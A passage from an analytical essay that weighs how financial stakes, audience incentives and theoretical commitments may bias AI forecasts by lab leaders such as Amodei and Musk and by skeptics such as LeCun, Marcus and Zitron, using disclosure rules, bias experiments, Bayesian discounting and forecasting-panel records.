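| Duty to disclose | Very little | Limited, as head of a private company | Extensive if the company is listed |

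A lab leader's rewards for being believed now are hard to separate from the rewards for being right later. Anthropic named all seven co-founders as selling shareholders in its October filing but left blank how many shares each would sell. If Amodei sold 5 percent of his shares at $83, he would receive about $1 billion, far more than any newsletter could earn, and that amount would depend on what investors believed that week. His remaining shares, worth about $19 billion at the same price, would depend on the company's later success.

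Investors who believe a lab leader's predictions also help them come true. Anthropic's offering and a private share sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion, which can buy computers to train better models. A skeptical newsletter that tells 100,000 readers progress will slow has no comparable effect on how fast models improve. A skeptic who predicts a crash could in principle cause it by frightening investors, but the share sales of 2026 suggest that no skeptic has had that much influence so far.

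Lab leaders also decide how that money is spent. The founders own only about a tenth of Anthropic but hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a company that owns a single special share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the prospectus, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. So when Amodei predicts rapid progress, he is partly describing what he intends to do. His forecast is like a builder's estimate of when a house will be finished. The estimate is informative because the builder knows the crew and can order overtime, but wanting the contract gives the builder a reason to promise an early date.

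Inside knowledge can similarly make a forecast more accurate and easier to slant. Lab leaders see new models before the public does, so they should be better at predicting the next few months. But outsiders can't check what lab leaders have seen, and in the theory of Marinovic and colleagues, a forecaster with a stake can slant a prediction further when public information is poor. Lower-ranking insiders can't easily serve as neutral witnesses, because most own shares too. Cameron reports an estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees had holdings worth more than $10 million after the listing.

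We know Amodei's exact holding but can only guess at Zitron's income because of disclosure law. An American company that sells shares to the public has to publish its finances and its leaders' holdings, and investors can sue over serious misstatements in its prospectus. Once the company has listed, the law gives executives considerable protection for forecasts that they label as such and accompany with warnings. The law is therefore much stricter about reported revenue than about predictions about AI. No law requires a newsletter writer to publish subscription income, and Zitron sets his own rules about his PR clients.

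The table may make penalties look more effective than they are. A lab leader can lose billions by steering a company badly but may lose nothing by getting a date wrong in an interview. Musk had made a long series of wrong forecasts about his own deadlines, and investors still bought a record $75 billion of SpaceX shares in June. Many of them presumably wanted a share in a successful rocket business, so the sale doesn't show that they believed his AI forecasts.

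### A skeptic with a lab

In most of these respects, LeCun has more in common with Amodei than with Zitron. He has investors, staff and a technology to develop, and the value of his company depends partly on whether people accept his forecast. In April 2026, a few weeks after AMI raised its billion dollars, he told a lecture audience at Brown University that "AI sucks", that LLMs aren't the future and that machines with human-like intelligence will need a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Founders in any industry make the same kind of pitch, arguing that the competing method falls short and theirs will succeed.

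LeCun's stake falls between the two groups. Each 10% of AMI was worth $450 million on paper after the March funding round, a small fraction of Amodei's holding but thousands of times the estimated yearly income from Zitron's newsletter. He can also bring about only half of his forecast. A billion dollars may help him show that world models work, but it can't stop OpenAI from building an LLM that does the same job.

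The timing test that favours LeCun and Marcus also favours Amodei. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published by OpenAI researchers in January 2020, reported that a language model's errors fell predictably as its size, training data and computing power increased. Amodei and three other future co-founders of Anthropic were among its authors. They founded the company a year later, so owning its shares can't be why they first believed in scaling. But they already had careers at OpenAI, which was betting on scaling, just as LeCun had colleagues working on JEPA before AMI existed. On both sides, people seem to have formed a view first and then founded a company around it.

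The best evidence for symmetry is that people on both sides may have chosen work that suited views they already held. If this kind of selection is enough to explain why Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, writes a skeptical newsletter, it is also enough to explain why Dario Amodei and others who discovered that scaling worked founded Anthropic to continue it. Someone who attributes Amodei's forecasts to money and Marcus's to conviction, or the other way round, needs evidence beyond the fact that each man benefits from his position.

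### Does a bigger stake cause a bigger bias?

A $20 billion stake probably distorts judgement somewhat more than a newsletter does, which is the main argument against symmetry. But bias can't grow in proportion to money. If a $100,000 stake moved a person's forecast by one day, a $20 billion stake would, at the same rate, move it by 200,000 days, or almost 550 years.

Experiments show that tiny stakes are enough to bias a forecast. In 1995 the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident, in which the injured person wanted $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded. Among students who knew their role before reading the evidence, plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than defendants on average,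 even though the roles were random, only a few dollars were at stake, and an accurate guess earned a small bonus.

When students read the evidence before learning their role, the gap was only about $6,900. A stake therefore seems to bias people more when they already have it while interpreting the evidence. Every prominent forecaster in the AI dispute may have formed their views before acquiring a stake, but they all had one when they interpreted this year's evidence. When the latest models came out, for example, Amodei already owned his shares and Marcus already had his subscribers.

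Medicine provides some evidence on whether larger rewards influence people more. A 2016 study of about 280,000 American doctors by Colette DeJong and colleagues found that those who had accepted even one meal from a drug company, usually worth less than $20, prescribed the company's promoted drug more often. Doctors who had accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed it more often still. The study can't show that the meals caused the prescriptions, because sales staff may choose to visit doctors who already like the drug. If the meals did influence prescribing, the first $20 has a large effect and additional money adds less.

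How much a person depends on the money may matter as much as the amount. If Anthropic's shares fell by 90 percent from the offering price, Amodei would still have $2 billion and wouldn't have to change how he lives. A writer whose income fell from $100,000 to $10,000 would have to find another job. So the income from a modest newsletter could give someone with no university salary, PR firm or earlier fortune a stronger reason not to change position than billions give someone who is already rich.

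The comparison changes again if lab leaders care about more than their own comfort. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. The promise makes greed a less plausible motive, but it may not weaken the incentive to make money, since a donor who wants to pay for vaccines can use every additional billion, far more than anyone needs for a house. Founders may also care about beating their rivals or about their place in history, and giving shares away doesn't reduce those incentives.

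So the difference in wealth is a poor guide to the difference in bias, though a better one to how much the bias matters. A lab leader with slightly distorted judgement can direct hundreds of billions of dollars, hire lobbyists and get a meeting at the White House. A columnist whose judgement is equally distorted can mislead a hundred thousand readers, which is a real but smaller harm.

### Is doom good for business?

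Lab leaders are harder to discount because they don't only praise their products. Several have warned that AI could kill everyone, and people disagree about whether saying so is good for business. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings can also advertise how powerful the technology is. LeCun thinks they are terrible for the industry, and told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman talk about extinction, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

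In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, lists several ways to profit from fear:

- Companies that train large models can push governments to burden their competitors, including those that give their models away.
- A technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable to investors.
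- Frightening claims bring cheap publicity.
- A company or a politician can pose as the one who will save everybody.
- New safety rules create customers for businesses that help others comply.

Ng also describes how people can become more extreme without planning to. Someone gives a mild warning, receives praise and attention, and gives a stronger one. Eventually they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. This is audience capture followed by the stubbornness in Prendergast and Stole's model, and it would apply equally to a writer who began by doubting one chatbot and ended up predicting the industry's collapse.

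Ng discloses that he sympathizes with AI developers and open source. He says that the motives behind any particular person's actions are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about policies. His list therefore describes existing incentives but doesn't establish that they changed anyone's mind.

LeCun's claim conflicts with the second item on the list, but both could be right about different audiences. Investors may take a warning of extinction as a sign that the product is powerful, while voters may take it as a reason to oppose the next data centre. Oreskovic mentions a growing public backlash against AI data centres among the industry's problems at the time of the listing, which fits LeCun's view. LeCun's view also makes Amodei look more sincere, since someone motivated by money would not choose the worst imaginable marketing. LeCun's own explanation is that Amodei is deluded. But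 LeCun also advises ignoring executives because they exaggerate the power of their products, and that reason is weaker when he thinks the warning harms those products.

Anthropic's prospectus offers a rough test of the theory that fear of extinction raises the company's share price, because it was written for investors. If the theory were right, Anthropic would have had good reason to discuss extinction at length. Lawyers also usually want long lists of risks in these documents, to protect the company against lawsuits. Yet Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This counts against the theory, though investors had probably already heard Amodei's warnings elsewhere. It also suggests that incentives affect what Anthropic emphasises to each audience.

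### Calls to slow down

In 2026, lab leaders also asked governments to slow them down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

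David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is the first incentive on Ng's list. A rich company with its own safety staff can meet new requirements more easily than a start-up, so the rules might protect Anthropic from competition.

The plan would also cost Anthropic revenue. If a 90-day wait held its revenue at $17 billion for a quarter in which it would otherwise have grown by 47 percent again, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in that quarter alone, and its spending commitments would remain. The wait would also delay its plan to close the loop, which, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. But he also found that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down on its own. A company that offers to wait only if everyone else does loses nothing until they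 agree, so its offer is weak evidence that it would accept these losses.

Lab leaders' incentives therefore conflict over how dangerous to make AI sound and how much regulation to request, but much less over how fast to say AI is improving. A sales pitch, a warning of extinction and a call to slow down all depend on the claim that progress is rapid. A lab leader who predicted a stall would undermine all three and worry the investors who are paying for the data centres. Lab leaders also have some reasons to understate progress, such as avoiding a public backlash or early regulation, but these are probably weaker. Most of a lab leader's incentives therefore favour saying that progress is rapid, which is the specific claim that divides lab leaders from skeptics.

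Skeptics have a little more freedom than lab leaders in what they can say. A writer can earn a living by saying that AI is useless, as Zitron comes close to saying, or that it is unreliable and dangerous, as Marcus says. Zitron needs AI to disappoint, but Marcus's warnings about propaganda and weapons would still interest readers if the models improved.

### Comparing the records

In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do any purely digital task at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The forecasts aren't identical, but both describe AI that outperforms people at nearly everything a computer can be used for. The predicted date moved back 24 months in the 28 months between them, so it was only four months closer.

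The first forecast was wrong by any ordinary meaning of "smarter", since AI agents were still failing almost every project in the Remote Labor Index two months before the deadline. To his credit, Musk has admitted for years that he is too optimistic about dates, but his forecasts don't seem to have become much more cautious.

Amodei's forecast has held up better. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025. A month later he said the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Infobae reported that Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

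Whether this counts as a success depends on whose code Amodei meant. Most listeners would have assumed he was talking about programmers in general, and a figure from one company can't confirm a forecast about all of them. Anthropic makes one of the most popular programming tools, so it was likely to reach 90 percent before almost anybody else. Its leaders could also help make the forecast come true by encouraging their engineers to use Claude. Even so, Amodei foresaw a large and surprising change in how people write software, and the official figure at his own company passed 90 percent no more than a year or so after his deadline.

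Zitron's claim that models had barely improved was wrong about the same period in the opposite direction, and by more. LeCun's example of the object on the table was disproved within the year. In these cases, Amodei was more accurate than the skeptics. But Marcus's prediction that nobody would build AGI in 2025 was more accurate than Musk's first forecast. Nine of the twelve forecasts about that year in Taylor's review overestimated AI, so optimists weren't more accurate overall.

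In a fair comparison, skeptics and lab leaders would answer the same questions on the same day, with probabilities, and every answer would count, so that neither side could pick out the other's worst quotations. The questions would need fixed definitions, such as the share of code that AI writes at a random sample of companies. They would also have to cover both the abilities that skeptics doubt and those that labs advertise, because in 2026 a test limited to mathematics would have favored the labs and one limited to arranging weddings would have favored the skeptics.

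A difference in accuracy between skeptics and lab leaders wouldn't show that incentives bias one group more than the other. Suppose lab leaders predicted that milestones would arrive 12 months too early on average, while researchers with similar information but no shares were 9 months too early. The lab leaders' shares could then explain at most 3 months of their error. Skeptics would also need a comparison group of people who share their expertise but don't sell a newsletter, a book or a rival technology. A comparison group for lab leaders would be harder to find, since nearly everyone who has seen the newest models has been paid partly in shares.

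## How much should a reader discount a skeptic's forecast?

A reader who knows that LeCun's company offers an alternative to LLMs could ignore his forecast that LLMs will hit limits, give it the same weight as anyone else's, or give it somewhat less. Logic textbooks warn against ignoring it, a mistake they call the circumstantial ad hominem. Hitchcock describes this in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* as tracing an opponent's position to a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias. But the warning applies best to arguments that readers can check, and readers have to take much of what forecasters say on trust.

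### When does a motive matter?

The philosopher Douglas Walton thought that an attack on the speaker was sometimes fair. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) examines disputes in which one side claims that the other's situation makes it inappropriate for them to hold a view or make a criticism. One of Walton's favourite examples was a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. If the child answers, "You smoke," that doesn't weaken the medical evidence, but it does raise a fair question about how seriously the parent takes it.

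Critics can make the same reply to Zitron, because his PR firm helps promote an industry he condemns. Constantin makes a different charge against LeCun in the headline "He's also selling the alternative". LeCun's words and conduct are consistent, but he gains if people believe him. Walton called this a charge of bias. A critic who went further and said that nothing LeCun says about LLMs deserves a hearing would be doing what philosophers call "poisoning the well", because that would rule out any reply from LeCun in advance.

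According to Scientific American, Walton held in his book *Media Argumentation* that personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue. A speaker's motive matters when readers have only the speaker's word for a claim, but it doesn't affect whether an argument is valid or a test result is correct. LeCun's argument that errors pile up as an LLM writes assumed that the model never corrects itself. Readers could see that assumption for themselves, so they had no need to consider his employer. His billion-dollar company is relevant when he calls the faith in scaling "simply false", because he is asking readers to trust his judgement.

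A claim is harder to check when someone with a motive chose the evidence. If a critic publishes ten questions that an LLM got wrong, readers can try all ten, but they can't see how many others the critic tried. Ten failures would be alarming in twelve attempts but not in a thousand. Readers have good reason to ask about the missing attempts when a critic has a motive, and equally good reason when an AI company releases a video of its robot folding a shirt. The best solution is a test on questions that neither side picked.

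### The size of the discount

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. The reader starts with the odds that a stall is coming and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(says "stall" | a stall is coming) ÷ P(says "stall" | none is coming)

Suppose a reader puts the probability of a stall at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. A forecaster with no stake predicts a stall with probability 0.8 if one is coming and 0.2 if not. If this forecaster predicts a stall, the reader should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes them even and raises the probability to 0.5.

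Suppose an incentive makes the forecaster more likely to say "stall" in either case, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7. The ratio falls to about 1.36, and the same forecast now raises the reader's probability to about 0.25, an increase of 5 percentage points instead of 30.

A skeptic's forecast of a stall still raises the reader's probability of one, even if the skeptic is rewarded for making it. If the skeptic would predict a stall whatever the evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's probability stays at 0.2. The forecast would count against a stall only if the skeptic were more likely to predict one when none was coming, and a reward for predicting a stall doesn't have that effect. A reader who concludes that the opposite must be true because the skeptic is paid to predict a stall has therefore overcorrected.

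The same calculation applies to a lab leader with an incentive to deny that a stall is coming. The table uses the same invented probabilities, reversed for the lab leader.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Probability of a stall, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | Stall | 0.50 |
| No stake | No stall | 0.06 |
| Skeptic with an incentive | Stall | 0.25 |
| Skeptic with an incentive | No stall | 0.04 |
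| Lab leader with an incentive | No stall | 0.16 |
| Lab leader with an incentive | Stall | 0.60 |

A lab leader's optimism should barely reassure anyone, but a lab leader's prediction of a stall would be more persuasive than a disinterested observer's, because it would go against the leader's own interests. A skeptic's concession carries extra weight for the same reason. Chollet praised o3 a month before he announced a competing laboratory, and readers who had discounted his earlier doubts should have given that praise more weight than a neutral researcher's.

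Nobody has measured these probabilities for any real commentator, but a track record helps in estimating them. Suppose someone has predicted a stall in each of three years and none has come. A simple rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, puts the chance of another false alarm at 4 in 5. Even if this person were certain to predict a real stall, the ratio would be at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and the reader's probability of a stall would rise no higher than 0.24.

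That calculation does not take money into account. False alarms are equally uninformative whether they come from greed, dislike of the industry or careless arithmetic, so knowing a skeptic's motive adds little once their forecasting record is long enough. Motive matters more when there is no record, as with a claim that LLMs will never reach general intelligence.

The table also assumes that the reader would have heard from the forecaster whatever the forecast was. Audience filtering breaks that assumption, because a television producer who wants a skeptic will find one whether or not a stall is coming. Even if the guest is honest and has no stake, the appearance of a guest predicting a stall has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence that one is coming. Filtering can therefore justify a bigger discount than an incentive does.

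### Is attachment to a theory a conflict of interest?

Under Bayes' rule, a reader should discount a forecast for bias in the same way whether the bias comes from pride or money. Disclosure rules often have to separate the two, though, and medical researchers have argued for years about where to draw the line. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, cite a survey in which 57 percent of leading clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of "non-financial" conflict. They think this is a mistake, and write that confusing interests in general with conflicts of interest serves to "muddy the waters". Substantial evidence shows that company money biases research at every stage, and they argue that attention to researchers' beliefs, experience and intellectual commitments diverts attention from this bias.

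A financial conflict is limited to certain topics. A surgeon who owns shares in a maker of artificial hips has one when writing guidelines on hip disease, but not when reviewing a paper about foot ulcers. The surgeon can also end it by selling the shares. LeCun could sell his stake in AMI, but he would still believe in world models, and a researcher with no beliefs about AI would have little to contribute. If commitment to a theory counts as a conflict, nearly every expert has one, and the label no longer helps a reader tell them apart. Someone on a company's payroll could also easily dismiss critics by replying that they are conflicted too.

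The best case against Bero and Grundy comes from research on psychotherapy, where investigators often compare a treatment they favour with one they don't. In 2013 Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found that the favoured treatment tended to do better. The average correlation between the researchers' allegiance and the result was about 0.26. Allegiance might not be the cause, since sensible researchers come to favour treatments that work. But the finding is hard to dismiss, and readers wouldn't learn of the allegiance under a disclosure rule that covered only money.

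Such a rule would also reveal Marcus's interest in warehouse carts but leave out his career-long commitment to explicit symbols, which is probably the bigger stake.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "non-financial" conflict of interest. *Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand* (Grundy, Mayes and colleagues, 2020) examines what people in biomedicine mean by the term. A handout by Grundy for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, lists the sale of books or programmes based on one's own nutrition research as a non-financial conflict. But income from book sales is financial, as is income from a skeptic's paid newsletter and speaking fees. If these are classed as financial, the only remaining dispute is about belief, loyalty and reputation.

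Bero and Grundy have the better rule for an editor, who can ask a columnist about shares and clients but can't usefully ask them to declare everything they believe. Readers don't need a rule, because they can find Marcus's commitments in his books and allow for them without calling them a conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy want institutions to manage wider interests through fair representation. For a panel on the future of AI, that would mean inviting both LeCun and someone who builds LLMs, rather than excluding both.

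### What disclosure, scores and bets can detect

Disclosing a stake doesn't show how it affected a forecast, and disclosure may do some harm. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. Bero and Grundy want fuller disclosure of financial conflicts but object to relying on it alone.

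Readers can use dated forecasts with probabilities to detect overconfidence, but only with a large sample. A scorer needs roughly a hundred "80 percent" predictions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time from one who is right 70 percent of the time, and more if the outcomes are correlated, as they usually are in forecasts about AI. Stubbornness is easier to detect. If LeCun, Marcus and Amodei each published a probability for the same event every three months, readers could see who changed their estimate after a surprising result. A forecaster could still slant the estimate by publishing a number they don't believe.

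Outside scoring keeps forecasters from grading their own work generously, but the scorer still chooses which forecasts to count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the public predictions it considers the loudest. By September it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only the one that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included Musk's prediction about AI smarter than any human and Amodei's about AI writing 90 percent of code.

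Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, judged the same people much more kindly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The ledger counts every missed deadline as a miss, while Todd gives credit for being nearly right. The ledger also selects for loud predictions, which are likely to be bold. Todd isn't neutral either, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Both scorers publish enough detail for readers to see why they disagree, which is more useful than either total.

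Bets are the only one of these remedies aimed directly at misreporting. Someone who offers to risk $4 to win $1 on a stall either thinks it is at least 80 percent likely or has another reason to bet, such as publicity. Suppose a newsletter writer privately gives a stall a 30 percent chance and bets $1,000 on it at even odds. The expected loss is $400, but if the bet attracts ten subscribers at $70 a year, the writer can still expect to profit. A bet therefore has to be large compared with the income it might bring in from a new audience. Even then it can't expose motivated belief, because people who have deceived themselves are willing to bet on what they believe.

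Commentators now have many opportunities to bet on their forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that prediction markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry. But a commentator with a large market position has a new financial stake in what they publish, since a gloomy essay might move the price.

### Panels with little at stake

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has asked the same people every month for forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, covers computer scientists, economists and other experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Panelists have much less to gain from any particular answer than a founder or a columnist does.

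The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between the forecasts of panelists from industry, universities and policy. This is a rough test of incentives, because if working at an AI company strongly biased forecasts, the industry panelists should have expected faster progress. Yet the panel as a whole expected much slower progress than lab leaders do. The leaders' much larger stakes could explain that gap, but so could their early access to new models or the kind of person who runs a lab.

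The institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026, defining it as an affordable system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

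By this standard, Marcus's view that AGI is coming, "just not soon", is close to ordinary expert opinion, so readers don't need to explain it by his incentives. The panel's forecasts give less support to the view that AI has already stopped improving. Among panelists who had also answered nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040.

Disinterested people can still be wrong, and on AI they have mostly been wrong in the skeptics' direction.

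| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems? | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
| Will AI solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem? | 60 percent chance by 2040 (LEAP, 2025) | Apparently yes, in September 2026 |
| What will OpenAI and Anthropic together earn, at a yearly rate, by the end of 2026? | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
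| How long a software task will AI complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours of a human expert's time (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

Todd reports that formal validation of the apparent Millennium Prize solution could take several years, but that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent progress the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament review scored 38 forecasts made in 2022 for an earlier contest and found that people had again underestimated AI, superforecasters most of all. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage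 points too low on a fifth, a test of computer security skills.

These mistakes make the panel an unreliable standard for measuring bias. In 2025, it would have led a reader to exaggerate the lab leaders' bias and overlook some of the skeptics'. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was badly wrong, but so were a thousand researchers who did not have the incentive of selling a newsletter. Todd himself had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

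The wording of a question can also distort the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring and the choice of respondents among the weaknesses of expert surveys. LEAP had a framing problem when it asked its panelists what share of them would describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid in 2030. Someone certain that progress would be slow might still expect 30 percent of colleagues to call it moderate, so the answer isn't a probability of moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

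In the most recent wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, respondents forecast what would follow from slow or rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5 percent a year in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 2 percent in the past two decades. Questions like this help identify the position of skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who mainly doubt that adoption will be fast.

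Superforecasters' stakes are low but not always zero. The institute also asked them when AI would beat them at forecasting, a question that affects their own standing. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputed the institute's summary of their answers as "bullish" and argued that the best forecasts come from superforecasters working with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so a reader should treat its objection like LeCun's criticism of LLMs and check it against the full survey.

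Readers may also be able to compare a skeptic's forecast with forecasts from AI systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. A bot doesn't depend on subscribers for income, though many bots run on models from the companies whose progress is in dispute. Bots have also succeeded mostly on questions with clear answers within months. Whether LLMs have a permanent limit is a less conventional question, and Alexander regards the accuracy of AI systems on such questions as an open problem.
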